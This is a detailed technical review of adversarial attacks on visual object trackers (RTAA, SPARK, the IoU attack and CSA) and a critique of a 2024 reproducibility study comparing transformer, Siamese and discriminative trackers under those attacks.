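f(Xₜ + Eₜ) + λ‖Γ‖₂,₁, Γ = [e₍ₜ₋L₎, …, eₜ]

Xₜ is the clean image, and Γ is a matrix of the recent increments. The L2,1 norm divides the matrix into groups of entries and adds up their Euclidean lengths. This penalty favours solutions in which whole groups are zero, which discourages the attack from changing more pixels once the existing noise works. The weight λ is only 0.00001.

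In the same test, SPARK needed 62 milliseconds per frame. One table in the paper gives a success rate of 78.9% with an average change of 1.04 levels per pixel, and another gives 74.6% with 1.36 levels. In both, SPARK succeeds more often than the simple attack and changes the pixels less.

Later papers did not all run SPARK in this form, which takes two steps on most frames and ten on every thirtieth, an average of about 2.3 per frame. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the untargeted version with ten steps on every frame, more than four times as many. Chen, Ren and colleagues ran the targeted version and give 0.3 as the largest permitted perturbation, whereas Guo and colleagues give 0.3 as the size of one step. Scores "under SPARK" in these papers therefore come from attacks of different strength.

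SPARK needs the victim's weights but little information from the victim during tracking. Normally, the attacker knows the template and the last predicted box. Guo and colleagues removed each in turn and measured how far the untargeted attack lowered the tracker's precision on OTB100. The full attack lowered it by 78.9 percentage points. The drop was 71.0 points when the attacker had to guess the target by running an object detector on the first frame and choosing the object nearest the centre. It was 67.7 points when the attacker had the template but used predictions from their own copy of the tracker instead of the victim's.

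### The IoU attack: trial and error on the predicted box

*IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to RTAA by the same four researchers, uses no gradients. IoU stands for intersection over union, or overlap. The attacker needs only to submit an image to the tracker and read the predicted box.

On each frame, the attack first runs the tracker on the clean image and stores the predicted box, which it uses as the reference instead of a human annotation. It also prepares a second image with so much uniform noise that the tracker fails on it. It then tries to find an image that is much closer to the clean one but still makes the tracker fail.

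The search alternates between two kinds of noise. All images at a given distance from the clean image form something like the surface of a sphere around it. The attack generates several random perturbations that move the current image along this surface:

d(I₀, Iₖ) = d(I₀, Iₖ + η)

I₀ is the clean image, Iₖ the current one, η the random noise and d the distance between two images. These tangential perturbations change the pattern of the noise but not its strength. The attack queries the tracker with each version and keeps the one that moves the box furthest from the reference. It then strengthens the noise by taking a small step in the normal direction, towards the heavily noisy image. It repeats both steps until the overlap is low enough or the noise reaches its limit.

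"Furthest from the reference" has a precise meaning, which takes the previous frame into account:

S = λ · S_spatial + (1 − λ) · S_temporal

S_spatial is the overlap between the new box and the tracker's clean box on the current frame. S_temporal is the overlap between the new box and the tracker's clean box on the previous frame. The attack minimizes S. Suppose λ is 0.5, so S is the mean of the two overlaps. One noise pattern gives a spatial overlap of 0.3 and a temporal overlap of 0.7, so S = 0.5. Another gives 0.4 for both, so S = 0.4. The first pattern moves the box further from the target's current position, but the attack selects the second because the first leaves the box close to the target's previous position.

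The finished noise also becomes the starting point for the next frame, as in RTAA. Jia and colleagues tested both links between frames on VOT2018, where SiamRPN++ has a clean EAO of 0.413. The full attack lowered EAO to 0.129. EAO was 0.149 without the temporal overlap and 0.134 without the inherited noise, so most of the damage came from the search within each frame. Random noise of the same strength lowered EAO to 0.301, so any noise of that strength would do part of the damage seen under the IoU attack.

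The attack is slow because it is simple. It averaged 21.2 queries per frame for SiamRPN++, 31.4 for DiMP and 54.2 for LTMU, a long-video tracker that can search again for a lost target.

### CSA: a generator trained on SiamRPN++

*Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) moved the heavy computation to a training stage. It trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size, to produce noise that defeats SiamRPN++, while keeping the tracker's weights fixed. It used two of these generators, one for the template and one for the search region.

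To train the search generator, Yan and colleagues took crops from the GOT-10k training videos and ran SiamRPN++ on each crop twice, with and without the generator's noise. The clean run gives a heat map of target scores. The loss covers only the "hot" positions, where the probability of the target exceeds a threshold.

The cooling loss acts on the scores in the noisy run. If f₊ is the score for target and f₋ the score for background at a hot position, training lowers

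max(f₊ − f₋, −5)

until the background score is five units above the target score. Below that margin the expression no longer changes, so the generator gains nothing from adding more noise. The shrinking loss treats the outputs for width and height, R_w and R_h, in the same way:

max(R_w, −5) + max(R_h, −5)

In a region proposal network, the predicted width is the anchor's width times e raised to the power R_w. Lowering R_w from 0 to −1 cuts the width to 37% of the anchor's. A smaller box also affects later frames, because SiamRPN++ sizes each search region in proportion to the last predicted box. If the box shrinks while the object keeps its size, the next search region covers less of the scene.

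The total loss weights the cooling term at 0.1 and the shrinking term at 1. A third term, weighted at 500, keeps the noise faint by penalising its squared size. As with the IoU attack, no fixed ε describes the strength of the noise.

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues call the two generators GANs, or generative adversarial networks. In a GAN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones. But Yan and colleagues left the discriminator out because training two networks together is unstable and the penalty on the noise already kept the images similar.

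The search-region generator is more effective than the template generator. On OTB100, SiamRPN++ has a clean success score of 0.696. Noise in the template alone lowered it to 0.527, and noise in the search region of every frame lowered it to 0.349. Attacking both lowered it only slightly further, to 0.324. The template attack, however, alters only one image patch and leaves the rest of the video clean. The shrinking loss strengthened the search-region attack but weakened the template attack.

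Once trained, the search generator processes a crop in less than 9 milliseconds and needs no gradients, scores or boxes from the tracker. The attack is white-box against SiamRPN++, with all gradients computed beforehand, and a transfer attack against any other tracker. *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* (2024), which applies CSA to TransT and MixFormer, calls it "semi-white-box", but the attack uses no gradients from either transformer.

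### Attack proxies and the question of applicability

All four attacks are designed to make the tracker lose the object. None optimises that outcome directly, because it depends on the rest of the video. Each attack computes its loss from an attack proxy instead.

Chen, Ren and colleagues measured the times in the table on OTB100 for SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone. The tracker itself took 16 milliseconds per frame.

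| Attack | Attack proxy | Victim's gradients | Work on each frame | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA | class scores and box coordinates of the candidates | needed | ten gradient steps | 215 ms |
| SPARK | scores of the candidates, with boxes to select them | needed | ten gradient steps every 30 frames, two otherwise | 76 ms |
| IoU attack | the final box | not needed | repeated queries | 1,184 ms |
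| CSA | heat map and box sizes of SiamRPN++, during training only | needed only when the victim is SiamRPN++, during training | one pass through a generator | 4 ms |

On this hardware, only CSA could have kept up with live video at 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame.

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues judged the applicability of each attack from these requirements. They asked whether RTAA and SPARK could run with the victim's own gradients, and whether the IoU attack and CSA could run as black-box attacks:

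| Tracker | RTAA | SPARK | IoU attack | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DaSiamRPN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TransT | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MixFormerM | no | no | yes | yes |
| ROMTrack | no | no | yes | yes |
| DiMP | no | no | yes | no |
| PrDiMP | no | no | yes | no |

The IoU attack runs on all seven trackers because each returns a box. RTAA and SPARK need a score and a box for each candidate, so Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues judge that they can run on only TransT and the two Siamese trackers. They also rule out CSA for DiMP and PrDiMP, saying that these trackers do not use a template and a search region.

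Other researchers have run some of the excluded combinations. Yan and colleagues themselves applied CSA to DiMP in 2020. DiMP has no Siamese-style template, but it searches for the target in a crop of each frame, and they added the generator's noise to that crop. DiMP's success score on LaSOT fell from 0.559 to 0.492.

RTAA can also be adapted to other trackers. Its inventors ran it in 2020 on RT-MDNet, a tracker that only classifies candidates, by deleting the box terms from the loss. In *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a longer version of the work, Jia, Ma and colleagues attacked DiMP by replacing RTAA's loss with the one DiMP uses to learn its target model. The sign steps and the inherited noise stayed the same, and DiMP's success score on OTB100 fell from 0.686 to 0.064. *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* reports results for RTAA on MixFormer, another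 pair that the table rules out.

"Not applicable" therefore refers only to the attacks with their original losses. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues kept these losses, so their study has white-box results for only one transformer design, TransT. The study compares TransT with MixFormer and ROMTrack only under the IoU attack and CSA.

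## The 2024 reproducibility study of seven trackers

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested whether attacks written for older trackers still work on transformers, and whether transformers withstand them better than other designs do. They compared seven trackers on GOT-10k. In separate experiments on other datasets, they varied the strength of the noise and compared predicted boxes with predicted masks. According to the project page, the paper was accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and by the 2023 ML Reproducibility Challenge, a programme for re-examining published results.

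The study used the official code for every tracker and attack, with the original researchers' released weights, and combined them in new ways. This tests whether the attacks also work on new trackers and videos, rather than whether another laboratory can reproduce the numbers in the original papers. For example, Guo and colleagues did not use GOT-10k when they introduced SPARK, so their paper has no GOT-10k results to reproduce.

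### Seven trackers and 180 videos

The seven trackers are three transformers (TransT, MixFormer and ROMTrack), two Siamese trackers (SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN) and two discriminative trackers (DiMP and PrDiMP). Each ran in one-pass evaluation on 180 test videos.

Papers report different sizes for the GOT-10k test set. *GOT-10k* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2018) describes 420 test videos and a further 180 validation videos taken from the training set, whereas Chen and colleagues (2021) tested TransT on a test set of 180 videos. The 2024 study almost certainly used the same test set as Chen and colleagues, not the validation videos, because its clean scores for TransT (AO 0.723, SR0.5 0.823, SR0.75 0.682) are all within 0.001 of theirs. The close match also suggests that TransT was running as its designers intended.

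SiamRPN's scores match published ones less closely. *Transformer Meets Tracker* (2021) lists an AO of 0.463 and an SR0.75 of 0.253 for SiamRPN. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues measured 0.406 and 0.101 before any attack, and they do not explain the difference. They tested DaSiamRPN with weights released for testing on OTB100. DaSiamRPN's clean AO was only 0.389, although its designers meant it to improve on SiamRPN.

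Even at its published score, SiamRPN would be a poor representative of the Siamese family. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, SiamRPN++ has an AO of 0.517, SiamCAR 0.569, SiamFC++ 0.595, Ocean 0.611 and SiamR-CNN 0.649, which is only 0.074 below TransT. The 2024 study compares transformers from 2021 to 2023 with two weak Siamese trackers from 2018, so any difference between the groups may come from age, training or general quality rather than the Siamese trackers' use of correlation.

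The transformers also differed in their training data. For MixFormer and ROMTrack, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used weights made specifically for GOT-10k. TransT's clean AO matches the version that Chen and colleagues trained on four datasets. The version Chen and colleagues trained on GOT-10k alone scores 0.671, which would have put TransT below MixFormer's 0.696 instead of above it. The study did not test whether the extra training data changed TransT's losses under attack.

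### Average overlap before and after each attack

The table gives the AO of each tracker, with the relative drop in brackets. A dash marks a pair that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues judged not applicable.

| Tracker | No attack | RTAA | SPARK | IoU attack | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | – | – | 0.597 (18.1%) | 0.716 (1.8%) |
| TransT | 0.723 | 0.048 (93.4%) | 0.137 (81.1%) | 0.532 (26.4%) | 0.679 (6.1%) |
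| MixFormer | 0.696 | – | – | 0.625 (10.2%) | 0.638 (8.3%) |
| PrDiMP | 0.645 | – | – | 0.585 (9.3%) | – |
| DiMP | 0.602 | – | – | 0.549 (8.8%) | – |
| SiamRPN | 0.406 | 0.032 (92.1%) | 0.279 (31.3%) | 0.364 (10.3%) | 0.382 (5.9%) |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.389 | 0.037 (90.5%) | 0.255 (34.4%) | 0.320 (17.7%) | 0.314 (19.3%) |

Only 18 of the 28 possible pairs have a result, and only six of those are white-box.

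RTAA almost completely stopped the three trackers it ran on from following their targets. Under this attack, TransT's overlap with the true box exceeded 0.5 in fewer than 2% of frames. The relative drops are nearly equal, and the small differences between them are not evidence about the designs, because when every tracker ends up near zero, the drop depends mostly on the clean score. If RTAA had left each tracker with an AO of 0.040, the drops would have been 94.5% for TransT, 90.1% for SiamRPN and 89.7% for DaSiamRPN, close to the actual drops.

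The IoU attack did much less damage, and the losses did not divide clearly by tracker family. The three transformers lost between 10.2% and 26.4% of their AO. SiamRPN lost almost exactly as much as MixFormer, while DaSiamRPN, which has the same structure as SiamRPN, lost nearly as much as ROMTrack. Only the two discriminative trackers had similar losses, at about 9%.

CSA was weaker still against most of the trackers. Yan and colleagues trained its noise generators on SiamRPN++, but the noise did not always transfer better to other Siamese trackers than to transformers. DaSiamRPN lost 19.3%, while SiamRPN lost only 5.9%, slightly less than TransT. The gap between these two closely related Siamese trackers is larger than any gap between the transformers under CSA. Training and the choice of weights can evidently matter at least as much as how a tracker compares its two image patches.

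Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Before choosing the size of their test set, Huang and colleagues ranked 25 trackers on many random selections of videos. Ranks were less stable with fewer videos, and even with 420 the standard deviation of a tracker's rank averaged nearly one place. They also averaged three runs for any tracker with random behaviour. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues give one score for each pair and no spread between runs. However, the IoU attack starts from random noise, and they found elsewhere in the study that its outcome depends on the starting point.

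The comparison also lacks a random-noise control. Random noise alone lowered the score of SiamRPN++ in the original tests of the IoU attack, so some of the losses in the IoU column may reflect a general sensitivity to noisy images rather than vulnerability to a search for harmful noise.

### SPARK and the large loss of TransT

The study's clearest results against a transformer came from the SPARK attack, under which TransT lost 81.1% of its AO, compared with 31.3% for SiamRPN and 34.4% for DaSiamRPN. TransT also had the lowest score under attack. It kept an overlap above 0.5 in 8.5% of frames, compared with 35.3% for SiamRPN and 31.3% for DaSiamRPN.

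Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues call SPARK's effect on TransT considerable but do not test any explanation for the gap. The Siamese trackers' small losses are in some ways more surprising than TransT's large one. When Guo and colleagues attacked a SiamRPN tracker with an AlexNet backbone, its precision fell from 85.3 to 6.4 on OTB100, a relative drop of 92%, and from 76.9 to 33.3 on the drone videos of UAV123, a drop of 57%. Those tests used a different score and different videos, so they do not establish how far AO should fall on GOT-10k, but they make a 31% drop look low for this kind of tracker.

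Backbone depth probably does not explain the gap. Guo and colleagues' tracker lost 78.9 points of precision on OTB100 with AlexNet but 29.8 points with ResNet-50. TransT also uses ResNet-50, so on that pattern it should have lost less than SiamRPN.

GOT-10k's low frame rate may have weakened SPARK. Huang and colleagues list the dataset at 10 frames per second, while OTB100 and UAV123 run at 30. SPARK carries old noise forward for up to 30 frames, an interval Guo and colleagues chose for 30-frame-per-second video. On GOT-10k, that interval covers three seconds and consecutive frames differ more, so the old noise should fit new frames less well. But the low frame rate alone cannot explain why TransT lost so much more than the other trackers, which were tested on the same videos.

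Another possible explanation is the processing that follows the network's output. Chen and colleagues describe how SiamRPN penalises candidates far from the last position and sudden changes in size, then smooths the final box. TransT uses only the position penalty. SPARK's loss compares the candidates' scores without these adjustments, so a false candidate could have the highest raw score and still lose once SiamRPN applies its penalties. However, RTAA's loss also leaves out the later processing, and RTAA still reduced SiamRPN's AO to 0.032, which weakens this explanation.

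The gap could also come from differences in how the researchers adapted SPARK's code to each tracker, or from attention itself. Attacking the version of TransT in which Chen and colleagues replaced cross-attention with depth-wise correlation would help isolate the effect of attention, because that version keeps the same backbone and prediction head. Its AO on GOT-10k is 0.628 without an attack. If SPARK did much less damage to this version than to the full TransT, cross-attention would become a more likely cause. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested only complete, published trackers, which differ in too many ways to show whether cross-attention caused the gap.

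### Rankings in the text and scores in the table

Several rankings in the paper's text do not fit its own numbers. Most concern the IoU attack, the only attack that ran on all seven trackers. Its results include the stricter scores as well as AO:

| Tracker | AO under attack | SR0.5 under attack | SR0.75 under attack | Drop in SR0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.543 | 17.2% |
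| ROMTrack | 0.597 | 0.678 | 0.536 | 23.6% |
| PrDiMP | 0.585 | 0.696 | 0.421 | 22.0% |
| DiMP | 0.549 | 0.653 | 0.372 | 19.7% |
| TransT | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.432 | 36.7% |
| SiamRPN | 0.364 | 0.442 | 0.107 | −5.9% |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.320 | 0.376 | 0.081 | 10.0% |

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues write that, by AO and SR0.5, ROMTrack is the most robust tracker after both the IoU attack and CSA, followed by TransT and then MixFormer. This order matches the retained scores under CSA, but under the IoU attack MixFormer has the highest AO and TransT ranks fifth of the seven. Ranking by relative drop does not support the claim either, since MixFormer lost the smallest share of its AO among the transformers.

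They also rank the discriminative trackers immediately after the transformers on GOT-10k. That order holds on clean video and for SR0.75 under the IoU attack, but PrDiMP and DiMP both retained higher AO and SR0.5 than TransT under the attack. The attack thus reversed TransT's clean-video AO leads of 0.078 over PrDiMP and 0.121 over DiMP. The two discriminative trackers had the smallest relative drops in AO of all the trackers in the study.

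The IoU attack lowered SiamRPN's AO and SR0.5 more than CSA did, but DaSiamRPN lost more under CSA on all three scores. The study's text describes the IoU attack as more harmful to the Siamese trackers, which does not match the DaSiamRPN results. SiamRPN's SR0.75 rose slightly under the IoU attack, from 0.101 to 0.107, but the clean score was too low for this to be evidence of resistance.

In the slides for the study's NeurIPS presentation, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues make the stronger claim that transformers are "generally more resistant" than other trackers under SPARK and RTAA. But TransT was the only transformer tested against either attack, and it lost a larger share of its AO than the Siamese trackers under both. Under RTAA, it retained a slightly higher AO than they did, at 0.048, but all three trackers had essentially failed.

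### Stronger attention and larger losses

The paper's abstract says that newer transformer trackers with stronger cross-attention are more robust to attack, but its conclusion says that transformers fall much further from their clean scores than Siamese and discriminative trackers do under the same attack. These claims could both be true, because the first compares transformers with one another and the second compares them with other families, but the evidence for each is uneven.

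The abstract's claim depends mainly on the IoU attack. TransT, which extracts features separately and then combines them, lost 26.4% of its AO. MixFormer and ROMTrack, which mix the template and search region throughout the backbone, lost 10.2% and 18.1%. Both lost less than TransT, which fits the claim, but ROMTrack lost more than MixFormer even though Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe it as having heavier relation modelling. Under CSA, of these three, ROMTrack lost the least and MixFormer the most. Only ROMTrack's advantage over TransT holds under both attacks.

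In the same group's tests on VOT2022, MixFormerM also withstood the IoU attack on its bounding boxes better than a version of TransT did. This adds another pair of trackers but is not a controlled test of attention, because the trackers differ in backbone, pre-training, prediction head and template updating as well as in cross-attention. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues do not measure the strength of cross-attention separately from the rest of the design. Their results are compatible with their explanation, but any of the other differences could also have produced them.

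The conclusion's claim has somewhat better support. Under the IoU attack, the transformer lost a larger share of its AO in ten of the twelve possible pairings of the three transformers with the four other trackers. TransT and ROMTrack lost more than all four, though ROMTrack's margin over DaSiamRPN was only 0.4 percentage points. MixFormer lost more than the two discriminative trackers, marginally less than SiamRPN and much less than DaSiamRPN. SPARK's effect on TransT also supports the claim, while the RTAA results are too close together to favour either side. The CSA results count against it, because DaSiamRPN lost far more than any transformer.

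Transformers with larger relative losses did not always end up with worse scores. MixFormer and ROMTrack still had the highest AOs after the IoU attack, so a user choosing among the seven trackers by that measure would still prefer them. The attack did change the choice for TransT, which had a high clean score but fell below both discriminative trackers.

All the evidence for the robustness of MixFormer and ROMTrack comes from black-box attacks, and the results for other trackers show that a small loss under a black-box attack does not imply a small loss under a white-box attack. SiamRPN lost 10.3% under the IoU attack, almost the same as MixFormer's 10.2%, but RTAA removed 92.1% of SiamRPN's AO. TransT lost 6.1% under CSA and 93.4% under RTAA. MixFormer and ROMTrack might hold up much better than these trackers against a suitable gradient attack, but the study has no results that would show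 this.

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They call the effect of the IoU attack on MixFormer and ROMTrack trivial and ask for new attacks that can challenge such trackers. They also conclude that existing attacks did not significantly challenge transformers in general, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total failure of TransT under RTAA. Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) later aimed to fill the gap in white-box testing with *TrackPGD*, which uses predicted object masks to attack transformer trackers.

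## How noise level and output type change the results

The GOT-10k comparison used one strength for each attack and scored only bounding boxes. In three further experiments, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues varied the budget of the two gradient attacks, varied the noise limit of the IoU attack, and scored predicted masks as well as boxes.

### Five budgets for RTAA and SPARK

The RTAA and SPARK attacks were tested against TransT on the UAV123 drone videos, with the noise budget ε set to 2.55, 5.1, 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8, or 1% to 16% of the full brightness range. At every budget, both attacks took ten gradient steps per frame, and each step changed a pixel by 1 level in RTAA and 0.3 levels in SPARK.

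The sixteenfold increase in ε made no visible difference to the success and precision curves under SPARK. The damage from RTAA increased until ε reached about 10 and then levelled off, so the statement in the study's slides that more RTAA noise does more damage to tracking holds only for the lower budgets. SPARK was the stronger attack only at ε = 2.55.

The effect of any strong attack eventually levels off, because a tracker that has already lost its target cannot do much worse. This may partly explain RTAA's plateau, but it cannot explain SPARK's flat curves, because RTAA pushed the same tracker's scores lower on the same videos.

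The noise itself did change with ε on some frames. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues measured its visibility with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and gives 100% for identical ones. They call a search region "super-perturbed" if its SSIM is below 50%. On one VOT2022 video, "bubble", SPARK produced these numbers of super-perturbed regions:

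| ε | Super-perturbed regions | Their average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 7 | 36.9% |
| 5.1 | 7 | 41.0% |
| 10.2 | 13 | 41.1% |
| 20.4 | 13 | 42.0% |
| 40.8 | 14 | 42.5% |

The number of visibly damaged regions doubled, although the average damaged region looked slightly worse at the lowest budget. Other frames did not change across budgets. In frame 7 of the same video, SSIM was 99.95% and the summed size of the noise was the same at all five budgets.

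### Why a larger ε need not mean more noise

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggest that both attacks are less sensitive to ε because they carry old noise forward. Suppose an attack can change a pixel by up to 2.55 levels on each frame and keeps its earlier changes. If it adds the full amount in the same direction every time, the total change is 10.2 levels after four frames and 40.8 after sixteen. At 30 frames a second, the smallest budget in the experiment could add up to the largest in about half a second.

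The fixed step sizes could also explain this result, though the study does not discuss that possibility. SPARK's ten steps of 0.3 levels can change a pixel by at most 3 levels, so neither a budget of 5.1 nor one of 40.8 limits it on the first attacked frame. RTAA's ten ordinary steps of 1 level can change a pixel by at most 10 levels, and RTAA levelled off at about that budget. In the original RTAA of Jia and colleagues, the step grows with ε and would have been 4.08 levels at the highest budget. With the step fixed at 1, the higher budgets mostly raised a limit that the attack was not reaching.

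Noise from earlier frames can still raise the total on later ones, so step size alone does not determine whether the noise is clipped. But the noise in frame 7 is identical, as expected if clipping never took effect there. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attribute the match to SPARK's penalty on noise, which could also have contributed.

### Clipping in the printed algorithms

In most gradient attacks, clipping after each step keeps the total change to any pixel within ε. The study's text describes clipping in this way, but its pseudocode applies the clipping elsewhere. For RTAA, each step is

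I_adv ← I_adv + clip(P + α · sign(∇L))

P ← I_adv − I

Here, I is the clean search region, I_adv is the attacked search region, P is the noise so far, and α is the step size. The clip function limits its argument to between −ε and ε. The first line therefore limits what each step adds but not the total, and it adds the existing noise again at every step.

For a pixel with no inherited noise, a budget of 10.2 and a gradient that always points upwards, the first four steps add 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and each of the other six adds 10.2. The total is 76.2 levels, more than seven times the nominal budget. On the next frame, the inherited noise is already above the limit, so each of the ten steps adds 10.2, for a total of 102.

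The pseudocode for SPARK clips the noise map that it stores for each frame, but then adds up to 30 stored maps to the clean image:

I_adv ← I + Σ P(t − i), for i = 1 to 30

The total can in principle reach 30ε, or 76.5 levels at the lowest budget. The printed sum also omits the map just computed for the current frame, probably because of an indexing error.

The code that produced the results may differ from the pseudocode, but the SSIM figures also suggest that the noise exceeded ε. For a small window of the clean image x and the noisy image y, one of the two factors in SSIM is

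(2σ_xy + C) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C) = 1 − σ_n² / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C)

Here σ_x², σ_y² and σ_n² are the variances of the clean image, the noisy image and the noise, σ_xy is the covariance of the two images, and C is normally (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.5. If no pixel changes by more than 2.55 levels, the noise variance is at most 6.5, so this factor is at least 1 − 6.5/58.5 = 0.89. The other factor compares average brightness and stays close to 1 unless the image is almost black. SSIM should therefore stay near 89% or higher, but seven regions at this budget averaged 37%.

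The SSIM values could also be low, however faint the noise was, if the calculation compared crops from different places. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues note on the project page that search regions after an attack may show different areas of the same frame.

Guo and colleagues, who designed SPARK, warn that simply adding old noise to new noise makes an attack more successful but distorts the image. On their original schedule, a pixel could change by at most 3 + 29 × 0.6 = 20.4 levels between resets. The 2024 study's ten steps per frame raise that maximum to 90 levels before any clipping.

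### The IoU attack at three noise bounds

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the IoU attack against ROMTrack on UAV123 with the limit on total noise, ζ, set to 8,000, 10,000 (the original setting) and 12,000. To save time, they allowed at most ten steps in the direction that strengthens the noise, while the original attack doesn't limit these steps. Without an attack, ROMTrack scored 69.74 for success and 90.83 for precision.

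| ζ | Success under attack | Drop in success | Drop in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.85 | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 65.46 | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| 12,000 | 63.61 | 8.8% | 5.0% |

Here the limit did matter, since raising it by half roughly doubled the loss in success. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues call even the largest drop insignificant and conclude that ROMTrack resists the attack well on this dataset. But the loss was still growing at a limit of 12,000, and the ten-step cap may have limited the attack. ROMTrack lost 18.1% of its AO under the IoU attack on GOT-10k, about three times its loss in success here at the original limit. The two results use different scores and videos, and the study does not make clear whether the cap also applied on GOT-10k.

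The random starting noise sometimes stalled the attack, which in some cases had not finished a single video after 48 hours. When the researchers stopped it and restarted from different noise, it moved on to the next video in less than two hours. Jia and colleagues had found that the type of initial noise made little difference to the damage, but they did not compare different random samples of the same type. Restarting may also bias the scores, because they include only runs that finished, and a run may get stuck because the tracker is resisting the noise.

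It is also unclear what ζ measures. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe it as a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Jia and colleagues plot their noise by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A colour frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.76 million brightness values. An L1 norm of 10,000 would change each value by less than 0.004 levels on average, far too little to disturb a tracker. An L2 norm of 10,000 would mean a typical change of about 6 levels, which is much more plausible. If ζ does limit the L2 norm, the same value permits stronger noise on smaller frames, with a typical change of about 12 levels on a frame with half the width and height.

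### Equal settings and unequal noise

Trackers can receive different amounts of noise even with the same attack settings and videos. The IoU attack stops once the overlap is low enough, so a fragile tracker receives little noise, while a resistant one may receive the full amount that ζ allows.

The amount of noise SPARK adds also depends on the tracker it attacks. In the original tests on OTB100, Guo and colleagues changed pixels by an average of 1.04 levels when they attacked a SiamRPN tracker with an AlexNet backbone, and by 1.67 levels when the backbone was ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 tracker lost much less precision despite receiving 60% more noise, so the gap would probably have been wider at equal noise.

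The seven-tracker comparison on GOT-10k does not report how much noise each tracker received, so TransT's large loss under SPARK might come partly from stronger noise, not only from greater sensitivity to the same noise. The usual stated maximum perturbation of 10/255 does not rule this out. Chen and colleagues also give this maximum for RTAA, which they used to test their LRR defence, but the noise is guaranteed to stay within it only if the code clips the total change, including inherited noise.

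A fairer test of tracker families would clip the total perturbation on every frame, scale the step size with ε, and plot each tracker's score against the noise it actually received. If one tracker scored higher at every measured noise level, a weaker perturbation could not explain its advantage.

### Boxes and masks on VOT2022

VOT2022 can score the same tracker on boxes and on pixel masks. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested TransT-SEG, a version of TransT with an added mask branch, and MixFormerM, whose masks come from a separate network. The evaluation restarted the trackers from anchors after failures. The table gives EAO under attack, with the relative drop in brackets.

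| Tracker | Attack | Box EAO | Mask EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG | none | 0.299 | 0.500 |
| TransT-SEG | CSA | 0.285 (4.7%) | 0.458 (8.4%) |
| TransT-SEG | IoU attack | 0.231 (22.7%) | 0.334 (33.2%) |
| TransT-SEG | RTAA | 0.058 (80.6%) | 0.067 (86.6%) |
| TransT-SEG | SPARK | 0.012 (96.0%) | 0.011 (97.8%) |
| MixFormerM | none | 0.303 | 0.589 |
| MixFormerM | CSA | 0.308 (−1.7%) | 0.562 (4.6%) |
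| MixFormerM | IoU attack | 0.246 (18.8%) | 0.359 (39.1%) |

The paper reports an 83.3% drop in box EAO under RTAA, but a fall from 0.299 to 0.058 is 80.6%. SPARK did more damage than RTAA here, whereas RTAA was stronger against TransT on GOT-10k and for most budgets on UAV123. The videos, protocol and tracker version all differed between these experiments, so the results do not show which difference reversed the order.

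Masks lost a larger share of their score than boxes did in 17 of the 18 combinations of tracker, attack and score. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that masks are more vulnerable, especially in VOT accuracy. However, the clean box scores are suspiciously low. During successful tracking, the two trackers' boxes had an average overlap of only 0.47 and 0.48, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for their masks. TransT and MixFormer both have an average overlap of about 0.7 on GOT-10k, even with failures included. If the predicted and annotated boxes followed different conventions on VOT2022, the boxes would have had less accuracy to lose, and the gap would partly reflect that mismatch.

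The choice of output also changes which tracker looks more robust. Under the IoU attack, MixFormerM lost a smaller share of its EAO than TransT-SEG on boxes but a larger share on masks. Its mask accuracy fell by 17.3%, compared with 5.2% for TransT-SEG, while its VOT robustness on masks fell by less, 23.1% compared with 27.9%. MixFormerM thus kept track of the target better but drew worse masks, which may reflect its mask network more than its attention layers. Its mask accuracy under attack was 0.660, lower than TransT-SEG's 0.710, although Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues write that MixFormerM was more robust on all three mask scores.

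Some accuracy scores rose slightly under attack. TransT-SEG's box accuracy increased from 0.472 to 0.477 under CSA and to 0.495 under the IoU attack, and MixFormerM's mask accuracy increased from 0.798 to 0.803 under CSA. VOT robustness fell in all three cases, so the gains probably came from the trackers failing earlier on difficult stretches. In their 2024 paper on RTAA, Jia and colleagues found that random noise also raised TransT's accuracy on VOT2018, from 0.596 to 0.601, while making the tracker fail more often.

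This explanation does not fit MixFormerM's bounding-box results under CSA, where EAO and VOT robustness both rose. The paper's text lists these gains under the IoU attack, but its table lists them under CSA. EAO rose by only 0.005, and without repeated runs it is impossible to tell whether the noise helped or a few failures changed by chance.

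## Two further studies, and whether the measurements agree

Two other papers from 2024 contain results for some of the trackers and attacks in the reproducibility study. Jia and colleagues ran their own attack, RTAA, on five trackers. *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers*, published in *Sensors*, covers TransT and MixFormer under RTAA, the IoU attack and CSA. Clean scores for the same tracker are close across papers, but scores under the same attack sometimes differ by a factor of nine.

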